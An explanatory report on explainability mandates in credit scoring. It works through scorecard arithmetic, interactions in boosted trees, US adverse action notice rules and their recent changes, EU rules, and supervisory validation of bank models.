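# Explainability Mandates in Credit Scoring and Bank Model Risk Management

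## How credit models work and what it means to check one

Credit scoring uses a statistical model to estimate how likely a person is to repay a loan. Banks, card issuers and online lenders use these estimates to decide whom to lend to, how much to lend and what interest to charge. The practice began in the late 1950s in the credit departments of large retail stores and finance companies, according to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007), and by the end of the 1970s most of the largest US commercial banks used it. Under the older method, a loan officer judged each application, often against a series of requirements such as a maximum ratio of debt to income. An applicant who failed one requirement could be rejected without anyone looking at the rest of the file. Scoring lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another, and it gives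 two people with the same record the same score.

US law requires lenders to tell applicants why they were refused credit, and bank supervisors expect banks to show that their models are sound. Such rules are called explainability mandates. Lenders have worked under them for decades, so the credit industry has an unusually long record of what happens when companies have to use models that people can check.

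### From an application to a decision

Before scoring anyone, a lender must define default, commonly as a payment 90 days overdue within a fixed period. The lender then collects past loans whose outcomes it knows, along with what it knew about each borrower at the start. Most borrowers repay, so defaults are scarce, and the Federal Reserve cites a rule of thumb of at least 1,500 of them. Credit records can yield hundreds of facts about a person, but a typical model uses eight to fifteen.

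Next the lender divides the values of each fact into bands and works out how risky each band has been. Poretschkin and Naeven (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, show the calculation using public data on 150,000 borrowers. Among borrowers with a monthly income of 2,692 or less, 8.8 percent defaulted, compared with 4.4 percent of those with 9,900 or more. For each band, the lender divides the band's share of all repayers by its share of all defaulters and takes the logarithm. The result, which credit analysts call weight of evidence, is −0.30 for the low-income band and +0.45 for the high-income band.

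The factors overlap, though. People with late payments often have high card balances too, and a model that counted both at full strength would count the same financial trouble twice. Logistic regression, the standard statistical method behind scorecards, deals with this by fitting all the factors together and giving each a fixed weight. Its output is the logarithm of the odds, which the lender rescales into whole-number points. The result is a scorecard, a credit model that gives points for each fact about an applicant and adds them up.

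This invented scorecard uses four of the five factors that FICO, the company behind the most widely used US credit score, lists for its own score: payment history (35 percent of the FICO score), amounts owed (30 percent), length of credit history (15 percent) and new credit (10 percent). It omits the fifth, the mix of credit types.

| Factor | Bands and points | The applicant | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
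| Payment history | No late payments in two years: 100. One: 60. Two or more: 15 | One late payment | 60 |
| Card balances | Under 30% of the limit: 70. 30% to 80%: 50. Over 80%: 35 | 85% of the limit | 35 |
| Length of credit history | Over ten years: 60. Two to ten: 45. Under two: 20 | Six years | 45 |
| Recent applications | None in six months: 40. One or two: 25. Three or more: 10 | Four | 10 |
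| Total | | | 150 |

The pass mark is 200, so the lender refuses.

Points turn back into probabilities through a rule that the lender sets when it scales the card. Suppose that a score of 200 means odds of 20 to 1 that the borrower repays, and that every 25 points double the odds:

odds of repayment = 20 × 2^((score − 200) / 25)

At 150 points the odds of repayment are 5 to 1, so the probability of default (the estimated chance that a borrower will fail to repay within a set period) is one in six, or about 17 percent. At the pass mark it is one in 21, or just under 5 percent.

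Setting the pass mark is a business decision, and lenders differ. If this lender earns $500 on a repaid loan and loses $10,000 on a default, it needs 20 repaid loans to cover each default, so it breaks even at odds of 20 to 1. At 5 to 1, five repaid loans earn $2,500 against a loss of $10,000. A lender with higher profit margins could accept the same applicant on the same estimate.

### Why some models are harder to read

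On the invented scorecard, cutting credit card use from 85 percent to under 30 percent adds 35 points for everybody. This makes the scorecard easy to read but also limits it. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) compare 85 percent card use in a clean fifteen-year file with the same use in a two-year file with recent late payments. A conventional scorecard assigns the card use the same value in both files, though a credit analyst would probably worry more about the shorter one. Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one factor depends on another.

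Boosted trees can learn interactions from the data. A decision tree sorts applicants through a series of yes-or-no splits (card use above 80 percent or not, a late payment or not) and assigns a number to each final group. Boosting software fits one small tree, fits another to the errors that remain, repeats this for perhaps hundreds of trees and adds up their numbers. Suppose boosted trees fitted to this lender's loans subtract 10 points for high card use when the payment record is clean, 20 points for a late payment when card use is low, and 70 points when the two occur together. High card use then lowers one applicant's score by 10 points and another's by 50, depending on whether they have a late payment, so no single row of a points table can show its effect.

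One interaction between factors is easy to write down, but a model can contain a great many. A scorecard with fifteen factors and three bands for each has 45 numbers, while a model that can treat every combination of bands differently could have 3^15, or 14,348,907. Real boosted trees use far fewer, but a reader would have to trace many trees to find out which combinations matter.

Neural networks are harder still. They pass an applicant's facts through layers of weighted sums, each computing new quantities from the previous layer's, so the numbers combined in the final layer may not correspond to anything a loan officer would recognise. Poretschkin and Naeven grade models by how much of the model the data determine. In logistic regression, the data only set the weights in a formula that a person has chosen. In a decision tree, the data also determine the structure, and in a deep neural network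 they shape the inputs to that structure as well.

Lenders can restrict a complex model without giving it up. A monotonicity constraint is a rule built into a model that lets a factor push risk in only one direction. More missed payments, for example, could never lower it. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated credit files in which heavier card use lowers risk over part of the range for some people with very short histories. A monotonicity constraint on card use would forbid that effect but allow other interactions. High card use could still lower the score by 10 points in one file and 50 in another.

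Lenders commonly compare models using AUC, which measures how well a model ranks defaulters as riskier than repayers. An AUC of 0.80 means that, for a defaulter and a repayer picked at random, there is an 80 percent chance that the model rated the defaulter as riskier. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two past borrowers who defaulted had scores of 150 and 190 on the invented card, and three who repaid had 180, 210 and 240. The defaulter has the lower score in five of the six defaulter-repayer pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

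### What "checkable" can mean

Checking a credit model can mean any of four things, and a model can pass one check while failing another.

The most demanding check is to read the whole model. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (Chi and Birbil, 2026) includes a five-row scorecard that can be read in full, fitted to the same public file that Poretschkin and Naeven used. More points mean more risk, the reverse of the invented card. A borrower gets 10 points multiplied by the share of card limits in use, 9 for any past delinquency and 1 for eight or more open accounts, then loses 1 for having a property loan and 2 for being 52 or older. A 40-year-old with half of her limits in use, ten open accounts, no property loan and one past delinquency scores 15, which a short table converts into a 26.8 percent risk of serious delinquency. Without the past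 delinquency she would score 6, and the risk would be 2.8 percent. Anyone who reads the card can see that it counts age, and can object. Poretschkin and Naeven left age out on ethical grounds.

Giving a reason for one decision is a narrower task, but even with a simple model it requires choosing what to compare the applicant with. The refused applicant fell short of the best possible score by 40 points on payment history, 35 on card balances, 15 on length of history and 30 on recent applications, which makes payment history the main reason. *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues, 2020) instead compares an applicant's points with the sample average. If the averages on the invented card were 75, 60, 50 and 30, the shortfalls would be 15, 25, 5 and 20, and card balances would be the main reason. Both answers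 are arithmetically correct for the same model and applicant.

A lender can test a model's predictions against outcomes without understanding the model. It sets some past loans aside, fits the model to the rest and sees how well the model predicts the loans it held back. If 600 borrowers each had an estimated one-in-six chance of default, about 100 of them should have defaulted. AUC alone would not reveal an error in these probabilities, because halving every probability would leave borrowers ranked in the same order. Chi and Birbil stress that a lender with a fixed cut-off needs the probabilities near that cut-off to be right. Outcome tests are also slow, since a new loan may take a year or two to show whether it is good. Lenders usually observe repayment only on the loans they make, so the lender will probably never learn whether the applicant with 150 points would have repaid.

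The remaining check is a review of how the developers built the model, including which loans they used, which facts they left out and where they drew the bands. FinRegLab's *The Use of Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2021), from a nonprofit research centre, notes that fellow modellers, risk staff and regulators can review every such decision, even for a complex model, though they may need different tools and more work. Sometimes the finished model does not show how it was built. Poretschkin and Naeven built one scorecard with bands and factors chosen by software and another with them chosen by hand. For minor late payments, the two cards ended up with the same bands and nearly the same points, so a reviewer would need the development records to tell which method produced which card.

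### Interpretable models and post hoc explanations

A lender can take its explanations from the model itself or from a separate tool. An inherently interpretable model, such as the scorecard, is simple or constrained enough for a person to follow directly. A post hoc explanation is a simplified account of what a complex model did, produced by a separate tool. One such tool, LIME, fits a small, readable model to the complex model's behaviour around a single applicant. Another, SHAP, divides a prediction among the factors using the Shapley value from game theory, which averages each factor's contribution over the orders in which the factors could enter.

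The boosted trees above show how the sharing works. High card use and a late payment together cost 70 points. If card use enters first, it accounts for 10 points and the late payment for the other 60. If the late payment enters first, it accounts for 20 and card use for 50. Averaging the two orders gives 30 points to card use and 40 to the late payment, which add up to the full 70. An applicant who paid down her cards and changed nothing else would gain 50 points, not the 30 she might expect from the explanation.

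Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against relying on such tools when the stakes are high. An explanation that matched the complex model in every case would be a readable version of that model and could replace it. So an explanation of a model too complex to read must be wrong in some cases, and the person who receives it cannot tell whether hers is one of them. Rudin also calls a model a black box if a company keeps it secret, however simple it is. By that definition, a scorecard is a black box to an applicant who never sees it.

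FinRegLab's *Overview* of its work on machine learning sets out two replies from defenders of complex models. They expect these models to predict better, including for people whom lenders have traditionally turned away, and they say that some supposedly interpretable models are too complicated for a person to follow anyway. The second reply has some merit. Rudin cites the old estimate that people can handle about seven things at once, and a typical scorecard has more factors than that. But the rows of a scorecard add up independently, so a reader can take them one at a time, which isn't possible when factors interact. Only measurement can settle the disagreement over accuracy.

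### Who wants the check

Applicants want a reason for a refusal, preferably one they can dispute or act on. Supervisors want banks to be sound, so outcome tests and development records matter more to them than the explanation of any one refusal. Lenders want profit. According to FinRegLab, better predictions and lower losses draw them to machine learning. They may resent a rule that keeps them to a weaker model, but they also benefit from checking, since a mistake in a model can lose them money on every loan. The cost of checkability is the accuracy, profit or effort a lender gives up to keep a model open to human checking.

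Developers of AI systems that plan and act face a similar choice. With a human-checkable strategy, a person can see what the system will do and why that should work, and can judge the plan early enough to refuse it.

Lending provides a precedent for requiring AI systems to act only on plans that people can check. The questions are whether lenders that had to make sure people could check their models kept using simpler ones, what they lost if they did, and how much of their experience applies to AI systems.

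## The duty to tell applicants why they were refused

A US lender that refuses the applicant with 150 points on the invented card must send an adverse action notice, which the law requires when a lender refuses credit or worsens its terms. Most of the duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the federal law against lending discrimination, and Regulation B supplies the detail. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the regulation and publishes an official commentary on how to follow it. Lenders that rely on a credit report have further duties under the Fair Credit Reporting Act.

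### Where the duty came from

Congress passed ECOA in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating against women, and later extended the ban to race, religion, age and several other grounds. This history comes from *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which campaigns and litigates for borrowers. The *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* added the duty to give reasons. A White House file on the bill, now at the Ford Library (1976), describes the duty in terms that have barely changed. Lenders would have to answer an application within 30 days and, if a refused applicant asked, give specific reasons. Lenders with fewer than 150 applicants a year could give them orally.

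The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) sets out the reasons for the duty, drawing on a 1976 Senate report and court rulings. The duty is meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain their refusals. It is also meant to help applicants, who can use the explanation to improve their credit record or correct wrong information the lender relied on. Congress also hoped for more competition among lenders.

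The reasons given in a refusal notice can deter discrimination only if they are true. To help applicants, they must also be reasons that applicants can use, but Regulation B's requirements for usefulness are much weaker than its requirements for accuracy.

### What the notice must contain

The statute's definition of adverse action, published on govinfo, includes refusing credit, revoking it, changing the terms of an existing arrangement and refusing to lend substantially the amount the applicant wanted. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* gives a lender 30 days to notify the applicant after receiving a completed application. An application is complete once the lender has everything it normally considers. The lender also has 30 days after taking adverse action on an existing account. If it makes a counteroffer, such as a smaller loan, and the applicant doesn't accept it, the limit is 90 days.

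The notice must be in writing and must state what the lender did, give the lender's name and address, set out the ban on discrimination and identify the federal agency that oversees the lender. The lender can then either list its reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. If it does the latter, the applicant has 60 days to ask for the reasons, and the lender has 30 days to reply. Businesses with more than $1 million in annual revenue get written reasons only if they ask for them in writing.

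A lender must specifically state the principal reasons for a refusal, meaning the main factors behind it. Regulation B expressly rejects the answers that the applicant did not meet the lender's internal standards or did not reach the qualifying score. Every applicant the invented lender refuses on its scorecard has fewer than 200 points, so the second answer would be true of all of them and tell them only that they were refused.

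Beyond this, the lender has to disclose little. Under the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender must name the factor but need not describe how or why it counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons, though it considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. Our applicant's lender could send a notice listing "payment history", "card balances" and "recent applications", and ECOA would not require it to include the score of 150, the pass mark or the points attached to each band.

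The commentary is stricter about accuracy. The reasons must describe factors the lender actually scored, and the lender can't leave out a principal reason because it looks odd. If a model marked someone down for the age of their car, the notice must list it, even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan. If an applicant passes the scorecard but a loan officer then refuses because of an unstable work record, the reasons must come from the officer's review. If the score fell in a grey band that sent the file to an officer, the reasons must come from both stages.

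The Fair Credit Reporting Act imposes a separate duty on anyone who takes adverse action because of a credit report, including landlords, insurers and employers. Federal Reserve guidance lists what they must tell the applicant, including which credit bureau supplied the report, that the bureau did not make the decision and can't explain it, and that the applicant has a right to a free copy of the report.

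If the decision involved a credit score, the applicant must receive that score and its "key factors". These are the elements that hurt the applicant's score, listed in order of their effect on it, according to the statutory definition the CFPB quotes in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023). The list normally has no more than four factors, but a fifth is allowed when one of them is the number of recent inquiries.

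The key factors behind the bureau's score can differ from the principal reasons for the lender's decision. For example, a short credit history might lower an applicant's score the most, while the lender refuses the application because of low income, which the score does not include. The commentary explicitly states that giving the key factors does not satisfy the duty under ECOA.

### Choosing the reasons on a scorecard

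The invented applicant lost points on all four factors, so the lender has to decide which losses mattered most. The commentary describes two methods, both of which subtract the applicant's points for each factor from an average and give the largest shortfalls as the reasons. One method uses the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants. A lender may also use any other method that produces substantially similar results to either.

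Suppose the lender's records give the averages below. (They replace the ones made up earlier to illustrate comparison with a sample average.)

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average at or just above the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 80 | 20 | 90 | 30 |
| Card balances | 35 | 65 | 30 | 60 | 25 |
| Length of credit history | 45 | 35 | none (10 above) | 40 | none (5 above) |
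| Recent applications | 10 | 22 | 12 | 30 | 20 |
| Total | 150 | 202 | | 220 | |

Card balances rank first among the reasons for refusal when this applicant is compared with people who only just passed, but payment history ranks first when the comparison is with all applicants. People near the pass mark often have a late payment too, so one late payment does not set this applicant apart from them, whereas a nearly full credit card does.

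Both methods produce the same three reasons, so the choice of method does not affect a notice that lists all three, but it changes the reason given in a notice that lists only one. Regulation B does not specify which method to use and, unlike the rule on key factors, does not require lenders to list the reasons in order.

Comparing the applicant with the best possible score, as before, gives the same top three factors. But a lender using this method to list four reasons would also cite the length of the applicant's credit history, which is longer than both averages. Whether this result counts as "substantially similar" is debatable.

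The reasons also do not tell the applicant how to get approved. The applicant needs 50 more points. Paying the cards down below 30 percent of the limit would add 35, and a clean payment record would add 40, so neither change is enough alone. Paying down the cards and making no new applications for six months would add 65, bringing the total to 215. That is probably the quickest route, because the late payment can count for up to two years. The lender could work this out from its points table in a minute, but Regulation B does not require it to.

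### Why boosted trees have no single answer

Both methods start from the applicant's score on each factor. A scorecard provides that score directly, since 85 percent card use earns every applicant 35 points, but boosted trees don't.

In the earlier example, the trees took off 10 points for high card use alone, 20 for a late payment alone and 70 for the two together. Three calculations describe this model correctly but do not all give the same main reason for the lost points. The late payment is the main reason under SHAP's average and when card use is added first, but card use is the main reason when the late payment is added first.

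The choice of comparison group also matters more for boosted trees than for a scorecard. Suppose most people just above the pass mark have a late payment but low card use. The applicant is then 50 points behind them, and card use explains the whole gap. If most of them instead have high card use and a clean record, the gap is 60 points and the late payment explains all of it. With a scorecard, a new comparison group changes the averages but not the applicant's points, whereas with boosted trees it can change how many points the same late payment appears to take off.

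A lender using boosted trees could come close to the commentary's first method by running SHAP with people just above the pass mark as the comparison group. This is a sensible approach, but it is the lender's own interpretation of the commentary. Neither of the commentary's methods can be applied literally to boosted trees, so the lender has no fixed result to compare with its own when judging whether the two are "substantially similar."

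Complex models also tend to use more factors, so lenders must decide whether to group related ones. Suppose three measures of card use each lower an applicant's score by 12 points and a late payment lowers it by 30. The late payment ranks first if the factors are listed separately, but grouping the three measures under "card balances" puts them first, with a total of 36 points.

A monotonicity constraint would not remove the ambiguity. In the example, high card use and a late payment already push the score in one direction only, and the ambiguity comes from their interaction. Restricting each tree to a single factor would remove it, because the trees would then add up to one curve per factor, much like a scorecard with finer bands, and the commentary's methods would apply again. But the lender would lose the interactions, which were a large part of the reason for using trees. A later section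 covers experiments on whether explanation tools produce accurate reasons in practice.

### The two circulars and their withdrawal

The CFPB addressed complex models in two circulars, which are public statements telling enforcement agencies how it reads the law. In circular 2022-03, issued in May 2022, it concluded that lenders are not exempt from giving reasons for a refusal when their algorithms are too opaque for them to identify those reasons. In its reading, ECOA and Regulation B don't permit a lender to use a complex algorithm if doing so means it can't give specific and accurate reasons, and a lender can't defend itself by saying it doesn't understand its own model.

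In a footnote, the CFPB pointed out that post hoc explanations only approximate the model, so a lender must be able to check that the approximation is accurate. It added that this may be impossible for some less interpretable models. Of all federal statements on adverse action notices, this came closest to telling lenders to avoid a class of models, but it applied only where the lender could not validate the explanations.

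The CFPB's Circular 2023-03, of September 2023, concerned the wording of reasons. Form C-1, the best known of Regulation B's sample notices, has a checklist of common reasons, such as too few credit references. A lender may use the checklist, but if the real reason isn't on it, the lender must change the form or write the reason under "other" rather than tick the nearest box.

The CFPB's circular gave examples of reasons that would probably be too vague. If an algorithm refused someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough, even if the lender used profession to predict future income. If a card company cut a customer's limit because of where he shopped, "purchasing history" would probably also be too vague, and the company might have to name the type of shop or the goods. The circular cited a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade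 Commission alleged that the card company CompuCredit had reduced credit lines partly because customers used pawn shops and night clubs.

Under new leadership, the CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. It explained in its Federal Register notice (2025) that it now wanted to issue guidance only where that was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, that it had less need of guidance because it was cutting back its enforcement, and that companies had no strong claim to rely on documents that were never binding. The CFPB called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and said it would keep reviewing the documents, but would not enforce or rely on them in the meantime. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in its *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, still listed both circulars as withdrawn in April 2026.

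The NCLC's summary, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), counts 67 withdrawn documents and says the CFPB did not question any of their conclusions in its notice. This slightly overstates the case, because the CFPB did complain that much of its old guidance departed from the statutes, and it singled out an opinion about fees for account information. But it did not specifically criticize either credit circular.

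The withdrawal of the circulars has a limited practical effect. The circulars stated that they created no legal obligations, and their main conclusions rest on passages that remain in force. Those passages ban vague answers and require that reasons accurately describe the factors scored, with no exception for complicated models. The U.S. Code (2020) similarly treats a statement of reasons as valid only if it contains the specific reasons for the action taken. Lenders and applicants have lost the agency's guidance on how these requirements apply to machine learning, including the footnote on validating post hoc explanations. A lender accused of using unreliable explanations therefore has more room to argue.

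### What the 2026 rule removed

The CFPB then amended Regulation B. The final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, was published on 22 April 2026 and took effect on 21 July. Its largest change concerns disparate impact, where a neutral policy falls harder on a protected group. Regulation B had contained an "effects test" since 1977. Under that test, a lending practice with a disproportionate effect could break the law even if the lender meant no harm, unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well in a less harmful way. The amended regulation states that ECOA contains no such test.

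The CFPB argues that the statute's wording covers only intentional discrimination. The NCLC replies that the Supreme Court had already allowed effects-based claims under similar wording in employment law, that the Senate committee had that ruling in mind in 1976, and that courts and regulators had accepted the effects test for about fifty years. The law firm article *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*, on the legal site Mondaq, is more sympathetic to the CFPB. It notes that ECOA lacks the language that usually supports effects-based claims and expects the case to reach the Supreme Court.

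Two lawsuits are under way. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued in Washington, D.C. in May 2026. They did not ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and written arguments run until 12 January 2027. On 29 October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second case in Massachusetts, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the NCLC, one of the organisations representing them.

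The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying, and it stopped for-profit lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programmes. It did not change the adverse action notice requirements in Section 1002.9, the list of protected groups or the duty to keep records. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, and the law firm Cooley stresses in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* that this includes deliberately using a neutral factor as a stand-in for a protected trait. Claims based on discriminatory effects are still possible under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and under some state laws.

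The change still matters for checking models, because the effects test and the notice reveal different problems. A notice that cites "card balances" doesn't tell a refused applicant whether the lender's treatment of card balances excludes far more women than men. Finding that out requires running the model on many applicants and comparing results between groups. The effects test gave lenders a legal reason to do this and to look for alternatives. A lender that makes no home loans and operates in a state without its own effects test now has much less reason to do either. Protection against discrimination therefore depends more on the notice, which is poorly suited to the purpose because it covers one person at a time.

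A separate rule of 1 May 2026 reduced the data regulators will have on why lenders refuse credit. According to the CFPB's summary in *12 CFR Part 1002*, small-business lenders will no longer have to report their reasons for denial in a planned data collection. They must still give those reasons to applicants.

### State law

States can go further than federal law, and Colorado has tried to. Its 2024 AI statute covered lending and other important decisions, such as hiring and housing. As passed, it required a company to give the principal reasons for an adverse decision and to explain how, and how far, the AI system had contributed. It also gave people a chance to correct wrong data and to appeal to a human reviewer where feasible. Regulation B contains no right of appeal and, as the "length of residence" example shows, no duty to explain how a factor counted. Colorado has since postponed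 its law, which is now due to take effect on 1 January 2027, and a court order limits its enforcement, so lenders have not yet worked under it.

### The European rules

European law addresses the same problem through the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018. It restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person. Companies may make such decisions in certain cases, for instance when a contract requires it or the person consents, but must then let the person obtain human intervention and contest the result. People can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

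For years it was unclear whether the duty to explain automated decisions covered credit bureaus, which calculate scores but leave lending decisions to others. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit bureau. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA about her score. It told her the number and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The judges reasoned that applicants would otherwise be left without an explanation, because the duty to explain would fall only on the lender, which did not have the necessary information.

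Under US law, by contrast, applicants receive a statement that the credit bureau did not make the decision, and they must get the reasons from the lender.

On 27 February 2025 the Court decided what an explanation has to contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests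 against the customer's.

That suggestion could produce a more useful answer than an American notice. The invented applicant might be told: "With card use under 30 percent and no recent applications, you would have scored 215 and passed." A lender can also produce such a statement for boosted trees by changing the inputs and rerunning the model, without having to divide the 70 points between card use and the late payment. It must still choose which changes to describe, and many may work.

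The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, adds similar rights to lending law. When a lender assesses creditworthiness automatically, the consumer can ask for a person to explain the assessment clearly and review the decision. A lender that refuses an application must tell the applicant without delay and, where relevant, disclose that it used automated processing. The directive also bars lenders from using data from social networks in these assessments.

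The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, treats systems that score individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. Their developers must document how they work, test their accuracy, make their output clear enough for lenders to interpret and design them so that a person can oversee them. These obligations were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027. The Act also gives people affected by such systems a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide one.

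The AI Act may favour simple models in one respect, because it covers only systems that can infer. The limits of that term are disputed, and Poretschkin and Naeven graded credit models with this question in mind. A scorecard whose factors and bands a person chose by hand has a better case for falling outside the Act than boosted trees do, so a lender might keep one partly to avoid the paperwork.

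None of these US or European rules requires a simple model. They regulate what a lender tells the applicant and, under the AI Act, how the developer documents and tests the system. A lender can use boosted trees and comply with Regulation B if the reasons it gives are specific and accurate. Choosing the closest reason on the sample form instead of the actual one breaks the rule, even if the model is a four-line scorecard.

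## Supervisors' rules for validating bank models

A bank examiner can ask for much more than the few lines of reasons a refused applicant receives, including the whole model, the loan data behind it and the records of everyone who tested it. US supervisors use this access to limit model risk, the chance that a wrong or misused model leads to losses or bad decisions.

From April 2011 to April 2026, examiners worked from *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, wrote it with the Federal Reserve, which issued it as SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many smaller banks, adopted it in 2017. The guidance covered models for trading, capital and financial reporting as well as lending. It did not require nonbank lenders to validate their models, though they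 must give reasons for refusing credit.

### What the 2011 guidance asked of banks

The agencies wanted each bank to keep an inventory of every model in use, in development or recently retired, so that it wouldn't lose track of models it needed to check. Each entry would list the model's purpose, inputs and outputs, limits on its use, the people responsible for it and the dates of past and planned validation. Documentation had to be detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it worked, what it assumed and where it might fail.

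The guiding principle was effective challenge, meaning critical review of a model by independent experts with the standing to get it changed. Under the 2011 guidance, this depended on reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers generally should not be people who had built the model, used it or had a stake in its approval, and a bank could tie their pay to the quality of their reviews. They needed technical skill, knowledge of the business and enough authority to be heard. The agencies suggested looking for evidence of this influence in cases where a bank had changed a model because of a review.

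The agencies did not trust a model's users to validate it, because people rarely challenge a result that favours them. A lending manager with a growth target will complain about a model that refuses too many applicants, but probably not about one that approves too many.

Validation had three parts. Reviewers evaluated conceptual soundness by examining the model's design and the evidence for its method, data and factors. Ongoing monitoring checked that the model still worked as intended when customers, products and the economy changed. Outcomes analysis compared predictions with what happened, including through back-testing, which uses data from a period not used to build the model.

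Banks were to review each model at least once a year and put it through full validation at some fixed interval. If reviewers found significant flaws, the bank should stop using the model or restrict it tightly until it had fixed them. If the flaws were too severe to fix, the bank should reject the model. The guidance left that decision to the bank and did not tell it to prefer a simple model.

### How a non-binding text gained force

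The 2011 guidance was not a regulation and set no penalties, but according to the law firm Davis Polk, examiners long treated it as if it were law. They could do this because an examiner who finds a poorly validated model can issue a "matter requiring attention", a confidential finding that requires the bank to fix the problem. Findings also affect the bank's supervisory rating, and a poor rating can hold up a merger or expansion. A bank with many findings to resolve therefore has little reason to argue over whether the guidance is binding.

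Banks spent heavily on validation cycles, documentation and separate validation departments, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Regulators eventually agreed that the 2011 guidance was being read too rigidly. In 2025 the OCC told community banks that it did not require them to validate their models every year. The 2011 guidance had asked for an annual review, which could simply confirm earlier work, but a cautious bank might well have treated that review as a validation.

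The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the guidance, despite its name, counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act, according to the American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. That law lets Congress overturn new rules.

### Taking boosted trees through validation

The same expectations applied to machine learning models. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models Factsheet* (2026) recommends independent validation, documentation and ongoing monitoring when banks use these models in lending.

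Suppose the invented lender is a bank that wants to replace its four-row scorecard with boosted trees. The new model uses 60 factors and 400 trees, each of which sorts applicants into eight groups, so it contains 3,200 numbers, compared with 12 on the card. Documenting this model is harder than listing it in the inventory. A newcomer can see how the card works from its points table, but a complete printout of 400 trees would be almost useless. The developers therefore describe which loans they used, how large each tree could grow, when they stopped adding trees and how the model treats some typical applicants. This explains how the software produced the model, but is much less helpful for predicting how it will treat an unusual applicant.

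Validators then consider conceptual soundness. On the scorecard, they can question each row and ask why a second late payment deducts 45 points. In the trees, software chose the splits. It found that a late payment and high card use together lower the score by 40 points more than the sum of their separate effects, a number no theory predicted. The validators can explain it afterwards (someone who has missed a payment and used up their credit has nothing to fall back on), but it is easy to explain a pattern one has already seen. They also can't do this for every pattern, because sixty factors make 1,770 possible pairs and 34,220 possible groups of three. In practice, they would have software rank the interactions by strength and would read the strongest few dozen. Monotonicity constraints save some of this work because they let developers guarantee the direction of a factor's effect.

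The 2011 guidance also recommended sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs slightly and looking for unexpectedly large changes in the result. The scorecard has such jumps (going from 29 to 31 percent card use lowers the score by 20 points), but they are visible in the table and the same for everybody, so testing one factor at a time covers the whole card. With the trees, the same change lowers the score by 10 points for a clean file and 50 for a file with a late payment, so a validator who tested only clean files would miss the larger effect. The guidance suggested varying several inputs at once for this reason, but with 60 factors validators can test only a sample of the combinations.

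Once the bank starts using the model, monitoring begins. One method is benchmarking, or comparing the model with an alternative such as the old scorecard. If the two models disagree about 900 of 10,000 applicants, the validators need to know why. They can explain the scorecard's results from its table, but for the tree model they need a tool such as SHAP, which they then have to validate too.

Monitoring also covers overrides, the cases where a loan officer reverses the model's decision. The agencies regarded frequent overrides as a sign that a model needed work. Overrides may be a less reliable sign with the trees, because an officer who can't see why the model refused someone has less basis for disagreeing. Updates to the trees are also harder to check. When the bank refits the scorecard to newer loans, it can compare the old and new tables directly. Refitted trees may have different splits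 throughout and still score nearly everyone the same, or may look similar and treat a few people very differently. The validators therefore have to compare the outputs and decide whether the change is large enough to require a new validation.

Opacity hinders outcomes analysis least, because the bank needs only predictions and results. Suppose the bank makes 12,000 loans and the trees predict that 5 percent, or 600, will default. If the prediction were correct and defaults were independent, the number of defaults would fall between about 553 and 647 in 95 percent of cases. The real range is wider, because many borrowers default together in a recession. If the bank observes 690 defaults, something is probably wrong, and a scorecard would have made this no easier to detect.

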